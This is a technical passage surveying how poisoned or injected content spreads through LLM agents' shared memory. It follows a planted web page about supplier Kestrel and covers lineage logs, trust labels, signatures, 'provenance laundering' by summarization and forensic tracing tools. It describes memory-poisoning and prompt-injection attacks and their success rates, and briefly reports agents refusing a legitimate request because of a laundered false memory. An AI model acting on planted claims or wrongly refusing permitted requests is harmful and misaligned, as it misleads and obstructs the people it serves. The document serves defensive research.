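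An attacker would try to mislead the research agent about its sources, and the planted page about Kestrel is in the same prompt as the request for citations. If the page attributes its audit claim to the national register, the agent may well name the register as the source of m1. Having a second model decide which inputs mattered doesn't remove the problem, since that model has to read the same text. Ouyang and Hou offer such a judge as one option and wrap its input in a fixed data format so that instructions inside a record are less likely to influence it.

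The other rule, which Ameur and colleagues call the sound rule, is to log every object whose text was in the prompt when the model wrote a new memory. Those objects are recorded as the memory's parents. The software can do this without access to the model's internals and without trusting the model's own reports.

The rule comes with a guarantee. Treat the model as a function

d = W(c, θ, ω),

where d is the new memory, c the prompt, θ the model's weights and ω the randomness in its output. Take a source s and any memory outside its closure Cl({s}). None of that memory's parents can be in the closure, or the memory would be in it too. If the parents' texts don't depend on s, then neither does the prompt, and so neither does the output. Going through the memories in the order of their creation proves this for all of them. Anything that s could have influenced is therefore inside the closure.

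The proof assumes that the sources are independent. If the attacker planted the audit claim on two websites, the closure of one page won't include everything that the claim influenced. The model may also have learned the claim in training.

The proof also fails if the model reads something that the software didn't log. Suppose the research agent sends the analyst a direct message about the audit, and the analyst writes m3 without retrieving m1. The log lists only m2 as a parent, so m3, m6 and the order are all outside the closure of m1, and a repair that follows the graph would leave them unchanged. Ameur and colleagues mention tools that read memory outside the framework as another gap. Lin and colleagues describe a less obvious gap in systems that save a model's internal state and reuse it to avoid processing the same text again. In one such system, reusing the saved state led to different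 decisions than recomputing it from the same visible text, because the saved state carried information from the context where it was built. A log of visible text would miss that information.

A system can log everything and then keep only the inputs that seem to have mattered. Ameur and colleagues tested a simple version that keeps the three objects whose embeddings are closest to the new memory. With a small model and 35 planted secrets, forgetting the secrets erased 526 objects under the sound rule and 56 under the simpler one. However, the simpler rule left readable memories that mentioned the topics of three secrets. With a larger model that summarized whole sessions, the simpler rule missed 13 of 71.

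Ouyang and Hou instead give each link a weight and count it only if the weight exceeds a threshold. Small errors add up along a chain. In one of their simulations, the weights started at 0.9 and shrank by 30% with each further step, so the fifth link's weight was 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would cut the chain there. These weights were assumed, but they show why a threshold that works for direct summaries may fail for summaries of summaries.

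For retraction, it makes sense to store both lists in separate fields. The complete log determines which records to examine, and the citations suggest why the agent believed each one. For m5, the log would list m1, m4 and whatever else the analyst had read, while the citation would be "m1 or m4". If the company used only the citations and the analyst had left out m1, nobody would check m5. The log alone would show that m4 was in the prompt, but not that the analyst had relied on it.

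### Passing labels along

Some systems give each piece of data a label instead of a list of parents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method from computer security to agents. The simplest labels for integrity are T for trusted and U for untrusted, ordered T ⊑ U. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label that is at least as high as both, so T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U, which means that anything made from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

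Costa and colleagues' basic planner, the part of the agent that decides on the next step, keeps the conversation so far and one label ℓ_σ for all of it. When a message with label ℓ arrives, the planner appends the message and updates the label:

ℓ_σ′ = ℓ_σ ⊔ ℓ.

The model's next output gets the label of the whole conversation. If the output calls a tool, the result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and all the data the tool may read. Anything the tool may write to gets the same label. For a record d in shared memory, this amounts to

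label(d) = ⊔ { label(p) : p ∈ C(d) },

where C(d) is everything the model had in its prompt when it wrote d.

Suppose the company labels web pages U, and the supplier's interface and the national register T. Then m1 is U, while m2 and m4 are T. The rule gives

label(m3) = U ⊔ T = U,
label(m5) = U ⊔ T = U.

The first result is right, because m3 would be unfounded without m1. The second marks too much, since the register alone justifies m5. A conversation's label can rise but never fall, so if the analyst later writes in the same conversation that Kestrel delivers in 9 days, that note is also labelled U, although it only repeats m2. A new conversation starts out trusted and becomes untrusted as soon as the agent retrieves m3, m5 or the note about delivery times. Over time, a large part of a shared memory could end up labelled U, and the label would then be of little use to the company.

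A two-valued label also can't identify a root. When the company learns that one page was planted, a search for U returns every record with any connection to the web. Richer labels fix this, such as those of Costa and colleagues, who allow a label to be the set of everyone who may have written to the data and join labels by taking their union. If the labels are sets of sources instead, the label of m3 becomes {planted page, supplier's interface}, and the join rule produces exactly the source ancestors that the sound rule would record. The two methods differ only in how much detail they keep, and they mark too much for the same reason.

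FIDES, the full planner that Costa and colleagues built, is designed to keep the label of the conversation low. If a tool result would raise the label, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable on to another tool without reading it. It can also query a separate model, which has no tools, about the contents and get an answer in a restricted form such as yes or no. The answer's label records that the data was untrusted and that only one bit came through. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents that use tools, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the basic planner when both enforced security rules and used GPT-4o.

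This works well against injected instructions, which take more than one bit to convey, but much less well against false claims. One bit from a planted page is enough to cause a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Did Kestrel pass its safety audit?"

Costa and colleagues mention, but don't use, another approach, which is to find the messages that influenced an output and generate it again from those alone. The lower label is justified because the new output has fewer inputs. This requires a second model call and an analysis to choose the inputs.

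### How LinEra records parents in Mem0

Ameur and colleagues added the sound rule to Mem0 in about 140 lines of code, as part of a system called LinEra. Their adapter implements Mem0's own storage interface, so the rest of Mem0 can use it like any other vector store. It works as follows:

1. When a message arrives, a wrapper around Mem0 stores it as a source object and opens a lineage context, which is a list of what the model is about to see.
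2. Mem0 searches for related memories. The adapter handles the search, so it can add every memory it returns to the list. It does the same when Mem0 fetches a memory directly.
3. If Mem0 calls the model, the wrapper also adds the earlier messages that Mem0 puts in the prompt, which are the last ten.
4. Mem0 inserts or updates memories based on the model's output. The adapter gives each of them the whole list as its parents.

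LinEra then encrypts each memory with a key that depends on its parents' keys. If object o has the parents p₁ to p_m, its key is

k_o = HKDF(k_p₁ ‖ … ‖ k_p_m ‖ F(S, t_o); I_o).

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, ‖ joins strings, S is the store's secret, t_o is the object's tag, and I_o is a text naming the object. F produces a separate secret value for each tag. To forget a source, LinEra changes S so that nobody can compute F for that source's tag any more. All descendants become unreadable at once, including copies in backups. This also destroys the evidence a reviewer would want after an attack. But the first four steps don't depend on the encryption, so a company could use them to retract records without erasing anything.

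Mem0 keeps the text of deleted memories in a history table, which is stored in a second, plain-text database that also holds raw messages. LinEra's wrapper keeps this history in working memory only. To test the difference this makes, Ameur and colleagues gave an unmodified Mem0 six messages, two of which contained secrets, and then used its search and delete functions to remove the related memories. No live memory mentioned a secret afterwards, but all three secrets were still in the files. Some of this retained data is useful for retraction, since a reviewer needs the old text of a deleted record, but it is in an unprotected file that operators may not know about.

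### The cost of coarse parents

With LinEra, forgetting the same two messages left only one of Mem0's eleven memories. In a longer run with 60 messages, 3 of 130 memories remained. Because Mem0 shows the model its last ten messages, every message becomes a parent of much that follows it.

Ameur and colleagues measured this effect on all ten LoCoMo conversations, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to write the memories. One setup summarized whole sessions and extracted facts from them, with three earlier memories in the prompt. The other extracted up to three facts from every four turns, with no earlier memories in the prompt. The researchers then had the system forget a random 1% or 10% of the turns. The answer score, from 0 to 100, measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

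| | Whole sessions | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Memories written | 2,229 | 4,172 |
| Average number of source turns behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories erased after forgetting 1% of turns | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Memories erased after forgetting 10% of turns | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after forgetting 1% of turns | 13.8 | 30.7 |

Lin and colleagues cite the 73.0% and 3.8% in their survey. Both figures arise because a memory survives only if all the turns behind it survive. If each turn has a probability p of being forgotten and a memory rests on f turns, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. For four-turn windows, the predicted loss is 1 − 0.99^3.8, or about 3.7%, close to the measured 3.8%. For whole sessions, applying the formula to each memory's own number of turns and averaging the results gives a predicted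 loss of 77.2%.

The comparison changes both the length of the text and the use of earlier memories. An analysis of a smaller model's log separates the two effects. In that log, forgetting 1% of turns erased 74.8% of the memories from whole sessions, but it would have erased only 18.9% if the model had summarized the same sessions without seeing earlier memories. Much of the loss therefore comes from feeding old memories back into the prompt, because each new memory inherits all their ancestors.

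Small windows improved the answers in these tests, but that may not carry over to the Kestrel case. Extracting a fact from a conversation rarely requires more than a few turns, whereas the analyst has to combine records from different places, so the company can't give it one record at a time. But the company can start a fresh prompt for each question and retrieve only the relevant records, so that the safety audit isn't recorded as a source for a note about delivery times.

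Coarse parents also do less damage when the aim is retraction rather than erasure. In the smaller model's log, a single turn had 58.2 descendants on average and 234 at most. Erasure destroys all of them, whereas retraction mainly means checking them. But if the company has to check dozens of records for every bad page, it may be tempted to delete them all or ignore the list.

### Storage

The links take up little space. In the smaller model's log, a memory had 24.8 parents on average. LinEra identifies each object with a 32-bit tag, so a parent list of that length takes about 100 bytes. An embedding of 384 numbers, at four bytes each, takes about 1,500 bytes. Ameur and colleagues also filled two databases with about 100,000 synthetic objects each. The database in which memories descended only from messages took up 178 MiB, and the one in which they also descended from earlier memories took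 up 177 MiB.

The overhead comes from using the links. A message typically had 9 descendants in the first database and 13,023 in the second. Forgetting a message took 7 milliseconds in the first and 60 in the second, which is still negligible compared with a model call.

Saving complete prompts would take much more space, since the same records appear in many of them. A store can instead keep the parents' versions, the fixed instructions and a hash of the prompt, and rebuild the prompt when needed, as long as the old versions still exist. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that finer logs also expose more private data. Even a graph without any text can reveal private information. LinEra leaves links, object sizes and creation times unencrypted, so a thief could learn that a forgotten message had existed and how many memories came from it.

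More detailed logs don't always help, either. A log can show that m1 was in the prompt when the analyst wrote m5, but however finely it divides the text, it can't show whether the analyst would have written m5 without m1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest logging each step and using the remaining resources to make it possible to rerun steps and to have people judge whether the evidence supports a claim.

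### Signing records

These fields are useless if an agent can fill them in as it likes. An attacker who controls the research agent could store the audit claim under the logistics agent's name, and the company would investigate the wrong agent. Lin and colleagues require every record to have a known source that the system has authenticated and allowed to make that write. They don't accept a flag in which the writer reports its own approval.

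Digital signatures authenticate the records. Each agent has a private key, which only it or its host software can use, and a public key that anyone can look up. Software computes a signature from the record and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. Ouyang and Hou's signature covers every other field of the record, including the parents and the time. They put the record into a standard byte format before signing it, because an attacker could otherwise exploit bytes that can be read in two ways. The record's identifier, two hashes, a random number and the signature together add about 160 bytes.

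A signature doesn't prevent an operator or intruder from removing a record. Ouyang and Hou therefore enter the hash of each record in an append-only log of the kind that browsers use to monitor website certificates. The log combines the hashes into one summary value. Anyone who has kept an earlier summary can detect that an entry has since changed or disappeared. To delete a record, the system adds a marker to the log and leaves the old entry in place. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no mention of signing or similar protection in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed.

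In Ouyang and Hou's design, the host software holds the signing keys and writes the metadata, and the attacker can add records only through the normal process. If an agent listed the parents of its own records and then signed the list, a compromised agent could sign a false list with a valid signature. The host therefore has to fill in the parents from its own log of the prompt. Even then, anyone who takes over the host can sign anything in any agent's name.

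Ouyang and Hou compared signatures alone with their full system in a scripted test without a real language model. Signatures stopped an attack that planted records directly in the store. They failed against an attack that planted false experiences for the agent to reuse, and against one in which the agent read untrusted material and wrote the harmful record itself. The Kestrel attack is of this last kind. Both signatures would be genuine, because the research agent wrote m1 and the analyst wrote m3.

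## How summarizing and paraphrasing separate a claim from its source

Many memory systems store neither a signature nor a parents field alongside a record's text, so the wording is the only evidence of where a claim came from. The wording may name a source at first, as in "according to its website, Kestrel Valves passed its safety audit". But a model condensing the note is likely to cut "according to its website", because the claim reads the same without it. Provenance laundering is this loss, through rewriting, of the mark that a claim came from an untrusted source.

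### What counts as laundering

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, give a formal definition under the name "semantic laundering". They attach labels to information, and each label restricts how agents may use anything derived from it. Let T(t) be the set of labels on a text t, and let f be a rewrite, such as a summary, a paraphrase or a translation. The rewrite launders t if the meaning survives and

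T(f(t)) ⊊ T(t).

The symbol ⊊ means a strict subset, so every label on the new text was also on the old one, and at least one old label is missing. The condition about meaning matters because a summary that leaves out the claim altogether doesn't need the claim's label.

In Wu and Gong's example, a company's research department works on a project called Titan under a non-disclosure agreement. An agent there logs a repair, and models then rewrite the log entry twice.

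| Text | Labels if software looks for the project's name | Labels if software tracks the origin |
|---|---|---|
| t₀: "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" | NDA: Titan | NDA: Titan |
| t₁: "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" | none | NDA: Titan |
| t₂: "Improved login security" | none | NDA: Titan |

Software that looks for the name can no longer find the label at t₁, so the first rewrite launders the text by the definition. The second rewrite has no label left to remove, but it makes the label harder to restore, because an employee might still recognize the "flagship project", whereas better login security could refer to any product.

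If the label follows the origin instead, as under the label-join rule, no rewrite can remove it, because t₂ still descends from the same log entry. Wu and Gong accept that such labels sometimes restrict too much. "Improved login security" reveals next to nothing about Titan, and a marketing agent could probably send it to customers without harm. Vagueness limits the damage from a leaked secret, but it does not make a false claim true. Rewriting "Kestrel passed its safety audit" as "Kestrel is safe" also removes the one detail that a reader could have checked with the auditor.

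Wu and Gong built a benchmark of 200 workflows in which agents from different departments pass data along. In 160 of them, the agents break company policy, and in 20 of those, restricted information passes through two or three agents on its way out. Keyword matching caught 65% of these 20 cases. GPT-5.4, judging each action separately, caught 80%, and Wu and Gong's own system, which sends signed labels along with the messages, caught all of them. Without the labels, the system's F1 score on the whole benchmark fell from 0.95 to 0.53. (F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of real cases found.)

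The fall is large, but 0.95 is not far above the 0.89 that a system would score by flagging every workflow, since four-fifths of them are violations. The published figures also imply that the labels led the system to block roughly a quarter of the 40 legitimate workflows.

### How often memory systems launder claims

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a typical case that doesn't involve secrets. An agent hears that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the memory system stores that Alice became an administrator on 3 August 2026. Later, an agent reads the record and gives her access she shouldn't have. A check for invented facts could easily pass this record because the claim did appear in the conversation. Designers mostly tune compression for task accuracy, speed and length, and a summary can score well on all three even if it omits who made the claim and that it was uncertain.

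In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Kwon found a laundering rate of 100% in Mem0 and LangMem, two memory layers that rewrite what they store, and 0% in a vector store that kept the original text. A simple classifier could still tell from the embeddings whether a text was tentative, so the embeddings did not cause the laundering. Agents then acted on how confident a record sounded. When a memory contained the unhedged false claim that Alice had only viewing rights, all three models tested refused her legitimate request. A forged reference to an official system made no difference. Tentative wording prevented most of the wrong refusals.

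Agents without a memory system have a similar problem when a long coding session fills the model's context window and the model has to summarize everything so far. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that this step is harder to guard than a memory system. A memory system selects what to store, so a designer can add a check at that point, but the summarizer must process the whole window and merges trusted and untrusted text into one summary.

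In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether laundered memories lead to harmful actions. In each case, an agent first reads untrusted text, such as a web page or an email, and a model condenses it into a memory. In a later task, the agent retrieves the memory and may take a risky action, such as making a purchase or changing a password. The attack succeeds if the agent takes such an action when neither the user's request nor a recorded confirmation authorized it.

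The researchers also measured the laundering rate, which they define as the share of malicious cases where the memory presents outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. Wu and Gong's definition doesn't quite cover this, because if a rewrite replaces the label "web page" with "user history", the new set of labels is not a subset of the old one. But a false label does more harm than a missing one, because it gives the claim an authority it never had.

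With Qwen2.5-14B writing the memories and no defence in place, 28 of 30 malicious cases that the researchers built from templates ended in an unauthorized action, a success rate of 0.933. Another test used 726 recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, 629 of them malicious. Without a defence, all 629 attacks succeeded. A content filter, which blocks memories containing things like web addresses or words about payments, passwords and deletion, lowered the success rate to 0.518 but also blocked 22 of the 97 legitimate actions.

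The next table shows how much the results depend on the model that writes the memories. All figures are for agents without a defence. The AgentDojo columns cover 96 malicious cases, separate from the recorded runs, that the researchers built around the benchmark's tools.

| Model writing the memories | Attack success, template cases | Laundering, template cases | Attack success, AgentDojo | Laundering, AgentDojo |
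|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.7% | 86.7% | 5.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 8.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 100% | 10.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.3% | 100% | 49.0% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.0% | 90.0% | 5.2% | 96.9% |

The laundering rate is high everywhere, while attack success ranges from 5% to 100%. The laundering rate is probably the better guide for a false claim such as m1, because the Kestrel attack works as soon as the company's agents treat the audit claim as something they already know. The attacks in the table work only if the summary keeps an account number, a workflow name or some other detail of the risky action.

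Summarizing removes the evidence that a defence could use, but it did not make the attacks more successful. When the agent stored the original text instead, every attack succeeded, but the text still showed where it came from. The laundering rate for stored original text was zero in the Mistral-7B runs, for which Xu, Xiao and colleagues report it. On the template cases with Qwen2.5-14B, a filter for typical injection phrases left attack success at 0.933 because the summaries no longer contained such phrases. With Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3-8B, a filter that searched finished summaries for signs of the source also changed nothing. On the recorded runs, a check that guessed the source from the wording let 98.4% of attacks through in its permissive version and blocked every legitimate action in its strict one.

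Having the model write the source into the memory's text did not help either. With no other protection, attacks on the template cases succeeded 96.7% of the time with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 86.7% for ordinary summaries, and 100% of the time with Llama3-8B under both conditions. This fits Kwon's finding that agents rely on confident wording and ignore the stated source. Xu, Xiao and colleagues' defence, covered in a later section, reads the source from protected metadata before a risky action.

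The absolute rates call for some caution because the models in the table are small, and the prompt for ordinary summaries asked for helpful memories without asking the model to keep track of sources. The rates also depend on the design of the second task. In a pilot with 94 malicious memories from the AgentDojo test with Qwen2.5-14B, the second task always proposed the risky action, and the undefended rate was 100% instead of 49%.

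### Checking a rewrite against the original

The best time to notice a lost qualification is right after the model writes the summary, while the original is still available. Kwon's FACTWASH does this by matching each sentence of a new memory with the source sentence that shares the most content words with it. It then runs seven checks, five on how the source qualified the claim and two on arithmetic.

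| Check | What it flags | Precision on new text | Recall on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | the source denied the claim, the memory asserts it | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Condition | an "if" has disappeared | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Hedge | the source was unsure, the memory is not | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Attribution | the person or document behind the claim is gone | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Temporal | the source gave a date, the memory has none | not tested | not tested |
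| Brittle | a conclusion remains but the values behind it are gone | not tested | not tested |
| Truncated | a total no longer follows from the remaining numbers | not tested | not tested |

The figures measure only whether FACTWASH's word lists recognize a negation, condition, hedge or attribution in a single sentence, which is a narrower task than the checks perform. Kwon used 105,596 sentences from biomedical papers, encyclopedic text and news that other researchers had annotated, and scored the lists on documents not used to extend them.

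Only the negation list clearly transferred to new text. Kwon attributes this to English having a small, stable set of explicit ways to say "not", which a list can cover almost completely, while people can express doubt or credit a source in countless ways. The scores only partly support this explanation, because explicit conditions also come from a small set, yet their list did worse than the hedge list (F1 of 0.64 compared with 0.76).

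Kwon's results from adding words are better evidence. Additions raised the negation list's recall from 0.88 to 0.94, after which no further candidates met the criteria. For attribution, the same procedure raised recall only from 0.42 to 0.49. In another test, Kwon wrote a set of unusual hedges and attributions and added 40 terms to catch them. Recall on that set rose from 25% to 92%, but on a second set of the same kind, written afterwards, it was 14%. Three more rounds of additions brought it to 29%.

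Attribution matters most of the four for provenance, but it has the lowest recall. A language model can find more attributions than the word list does. When Kwon gave Claude Haiku 4.5 one sentence at a time and asked whether the sentence attributed its claim to anyone, recall on 200 sentences was 0.60, compared with 0.45 for the word list.

Asking a model to judge the whole rewrite worked less well on memories that a real system had produced. On 44 of these, Haiku found 30% of the misleading ones, the larger Claude Sonnet 5 found 50%, and FACTWASH found 95%. Haiku did better on 46 memories with wording chosen to evade the lists, where it found 92% and FACTWASH found 58%. In their explanations, the models often wrote that the memory preserved the core fact, but laundered claims do that by definition. The 95% is probably too high, because Kwon reports the same figure for the set of memories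 used to tune FACTWASH. Its precision there was 0.73, so about one flag in four was a false alarm.

Kwon also ran FACTWASH on unmodified Mem0. Mem0 produced eight memories from ten pieces of hearsay, and FACTWASH flagged five of them. In one, Mem0 had turned a rumour that Alice had administrator access into a statement that she was promoted in late July or early August, a date that wasn't in the source. FACTWASH also wrongly flagged one of five memories based on confident statements. With only eight hearsay memories, the 95% interval for the share flagged is 31% to 86%. The result doesn't conflict with the 100% reported in *Manufactured Confidence*, since FACTWASH misses some laundered claims.

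How useful such checks are depends on what a company's agents read. In conversations built around hearsay, 11 of 20 misleading memories had lost a hedge, an attribution or a similar qualification. In business email, only two of 29 had lost one, and in the other 27 the model had invented, inferred or garbled the claim. Kwon alone labelled the emails, and on a second pass agreed with the earlier labels in only 70% of cases, so the direction of this difference is more reliable than its size.

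Repeated rewriting can also break the link between a memory and its source. If a heavy paraphrase shares too few words with its source, FACTWASH can't match the sentences and reports the memory as uncheckable. This happened in one of three chains of rewrites that Kwon tried. The report is accurate, but it leaves the operator without a link to the source where the text has changed most.

FACTWASH would not have stopped m1 either. The planted page states without a hedge that Kestrel passed its audit, so the research agent had none to drop. The reason to distrust the claim was the page's address, which is metadata and may not appear in either text.

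### Recovering links from the text itself

If a company didn't log which earlier records each record came from, or if its log has gaps, it can still search for records whose text resembles the planted claim.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built NeuroTaint, which audits an agent's log after a run. For each sensitive action, such as sending an email or writing a report, it compares the action's content with the untrusted sources that might have influenced it. The comparison starts with the cheapest test:

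1. **Marker.** NeuroTaint adds a random string to the source when the agent first reads it. If the string turns up in the action, the link is practically certain.
2. **Shared wording.** It finds the longest sequence that the two texts share and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A ratio of 0.15 is normally enough for a flag.
3. **Similar meaning.** It computes an embedding for each text and measures the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the embeddings point in almost the same direction. The usual threshold is 0.60, or 0.85 for content retrieved from memory.
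4. **Fragments.** It splits the source into short pieces and compares each one with the action, because one planted sentence barely affects the embedding of a long page.

If none of these finds a link, NeuroTaint prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source had been replaced with neutral text. This check is meant to catch sources that changed what the agent did even though none of their wording remains.

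Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built from 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. They designed half of the scenarios so that the source would influence the action.

| Scenarios | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Source influences the action** | | |
| Wording reused exactly or nearly so | 60 | 60 |
| Content spread over several fragments | 15 | 15 |
| Paraphrased over several steps | 42 | 35 |
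| Carried across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 |
| Source changes the action without appearing in it | 40 | 37 |
| Other | 13 | 12 |
| **Source does not influence the action** | | |
| Action is on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 |
| Model could have written the content from general knowledge | 6 | 1 |
| Other | 180 | 1 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real links, a recall of 0.935, and wrongly flagged 16 of the 200 harmless scenarios, for a precision of 0.921. FIDES had a recall of 0.540 and a precision of 0.505, but Costa and colleagues built this planner to enforce rules during a run, not to reconstruct links afterwards.

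Repeated paraphrasing caused more misses than anything else, at one scenario in six. The false alarms are more troubling, because NeuroTaint flagged every harmless scenario in which the action only shared a topic with the source. The overall false-positive rate is as low as 8% only because such scenarios make up 14 of the 200. If they made up a quarter, the same error rates would give a false-positive rate of about 26%. The share may be even higher in a purchasing department's shared memory, which is full of records about the same few suppliers.

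Even the 8% may be too favourable. Cai and colleagues mention that "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95. If this means that the harmless scenarios had a stricter threshold than the contaminated ones, an operator could not reproduce the result, since nobody knows in advance which records are harmless. NeuroTaint's task was also easier than finding a source among thousands of unrelated texts, because the log narrowed down the sources for each action and NeuroTaint stored labels with memories and restored them on retrieval.

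Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, trace single sentences. For each sentence that an agent writes, their software finds the passage in each input document that fits it best word by word, again using embeddings. It then compares the whole sentence with each of these passages and picks the document with the highest similarity. If the chosen passage carried a source label with confidence c, the sentence inherits the label with confidence

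c′ = c · Sim(s, w),

where s is the sentence and w the passage. The software assigns whatever is left, 1 − Σc′, to the model's own knowledge. In one recorded session, a sentence inherited 72% from the user's prompt and 28% from the model.

Searching for passages worked clearly better than older methods. The model had paraphrased so heavily that edit distance and BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, scored nearly all of the 71 test sentences below the usual thresholds for plagiarism or duplicates. Comparing passages gave a higher similarity than comparing whole documents for 84.5% of the sentences.

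The error rates are still high. Hou and colleagues tested whether the software could tell if a sentence came from the user's prompt, the web or the model itself, using ten questions in Chinese with web pages as material. It was right for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which of three models had written the answer. When they combined the questions into longer sessions, accuracy fell to 55% to 63%. The most relevant figure for a planted web page is the share of web-based sentences that the software assigned to the web, which was 60% for two of the models and 86% for the third. Part of the error may come from the labels, since the researchers had labelled a fourth model's answers to the same questions.

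The confidence values do little to distinguish good links from bad ones. At the level of source types, they differed from actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average. A similarity of 0.72 means two texts are fairly close, but the method gives no basis for reading that as a 72% share of the influence.

The method often attributed sentences from web pages to the user's question, because questions and answers use much the same words. This mistake would carry over to a shared memory. If a buyer asks "Is Kestrel safe?", the answer "Kestrel is safe" may resemble the question more than it resembles the planted page.

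The other mistake appeared when Hou and colleagues compared each sentence with each input sentence individually. Accuracy dropped to between 41% and 57%. A web page contributed one to six thousand sentences and the prompt two or three, so the closest match was usually on the web page by chance. The more text a store contains, the more likely some of it is to resemble a given sentence by chance. Hou and colleagues did not test their method against attackers and leave security out of scope.

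### A copy or an independent finding

Better embeddings would reduce some of these errors, but not those that arise when the same sentence could have come from different sources. Suppose the shared memory contains the sentence "Kestrel has cleared its safety inspection". An agent may have written it after reading m1, or after consulting the inspectorate's own database without seeing m1. The text is the same either way, so any method that compares only this sentence with m1 gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in one.

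Bayes' rule shows how much the texts can contribute:

P(copy | texts) / P(independent | texts) = [P(texts | copy) / P(texts | independent)] × [P(copy) / P(independent)].

The first factor on the right measures how much more likely these two texts are if one is a copy than if they were written independently. It is large when they share something arbitrary, such as an odd phrase, an invented figure or one of NeuroTaint's markers, because two authors are unlikely to produce the same one independently. For a short, common statement, the factor is close to 1, and the answer depends almost entirely on what was known beforehand. Summarizing and paraphrasing tend to push the factor towards 1 by removing odd phrases and markers.

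Careful agents who check different sources are less likely to arrive separately at the same falsehood than at the same truth, so a close match to a known falsehood is somewhat more suspicious than a close match to a fact. But planted claims often contain something true. Kestrel might have passed an audit years ago or at another factory, and an honest source's record of that audit could look almost the same as m1.

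Descendants such as m6 need not resemble the root, whereas a record that Kestrel failed its safety audit contradicts m1 despite sharing nearly all of its words.

For retraction, the most important distinction is between a copy and an independent finding. A copy of m1 should be retracted with m1, but an independent finding could justify keeping m5. If the company mistakes the finding for a copy, it withdraws its best evidence, while the opposite mistake leaves a false claim in place because a copy of it seems to confirm it. The difference lies in what the agent had read, which the company can check in a log of the agent's prompts but can't determine from the wording.

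The size of the store makes matters worse. Take an illustrative memory of 10,000 records, 20 of which derive from a planted claim, and a tracker with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It finds 18 of the 20. It also flags 2% of the other 9,980 records, or about 200. Of its 218 flags, 18 are right, which is about 8%. In general,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and π the share of records that really derive from the claim, here 0.002.

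The formula shows why NeuroTaint's precision on TaintBench doesn't carry over to a real store. Half of TaintBench's scenarios contained a real link, so π was 0.5. With the same recall and false-positive rate but only 20 derivatives among 10,000 records, NeuroTaint's precision would be about 2% instead of 92%. For half of the flags in the example to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.2%.

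Even an incomplete log improves these odds by reducing the number of records to compare. If it shows that only 300 records, including all 20 derivatives, could have been influenced by the planted page, the tracker wrongly flags about six of the other 280, and three-quarters of its flags are right. That may be too optimistic, since these 300 records are more likely to be about Kestrel. With a false-positive rate of 20% among them, the tracker would wrongly flag 56 records and only about a quarter of its flags would be right, but someone could still check all 74 flagged records by hand.

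The tracker would still miss two of the 20 derivatives. Judging by TaintBench, these are probably heavily paraphrased records, and anything agents later derived from them may also go unnoticed.

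## Finding the memory entry behind a bad output

Logs and text comparison both start from a claim already known to be false, but the company is more likely to notice the damage first. For example, the Kestrel valves fail an inspection, and an investigator has to work out why the purchasing agent ordered them. The investigator knows about a1 but hasn't found m1.

Most research on this problem deals with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of texts and a model answers a question from the results. In basic RAG the model never writes to the store, so if planted text causes a wrong answer, the model read that text directly. In an agent's memory, the record the model reads may be several rewrites removed from the planted text. RAG methods therefore trace a bad output only as far back as the records the model had just read.

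### Asking which texts support the wrong answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system called RAGForensics. It starts when a user reports a question and the wrong answer that came back:

1. The software repeats the search and takes the K texts closest to the question. In the tests, K was 5.
2. A judge model reads each text together with the question and the wrong answer, and decides whether the text tries to bring about that answer. Its instructions tell it to ignore whether the answer is true.
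3. The software removes the texts that the judge flagged and searches again, which brings up the next closest texts.
4. The loop ends when the judge has cleared K texts.

Without the loop, an attacker could plant more texts than one search returns. Accuracy stayed about the same when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of planted texts per question from 5 to 40.

The main tests used three sets of general-knowledge questions and three attacks, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and flagged between 0.4% and 2.7% of the harmless ones. The judge checks only the texts that the search returns, including about five harmless ones per report, so even the highest rate means about one wrongly flagged text in every seven reports. A tracker with a similar rate that checks a whole store would wrongly flag far more.

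For comparison, the researchers also had the answering model explain which retrieved texts it had used. These explanations left out between 17% and 33% of the planted texts that stated false facts, but almost none of those that contained instructions. This is some evidence that a model's own citations are the weakest kind of provenance link.

A wrong answer can also come from the model itself. To test for this, RAGForensics removes the flagged texts and runs the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, it attributes the error to the model rather than to an attack. But the answer would also come back if the judge had missed the planted texts, so the test can misclassify an attack as a model error.

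### Scoring each text's responsibility

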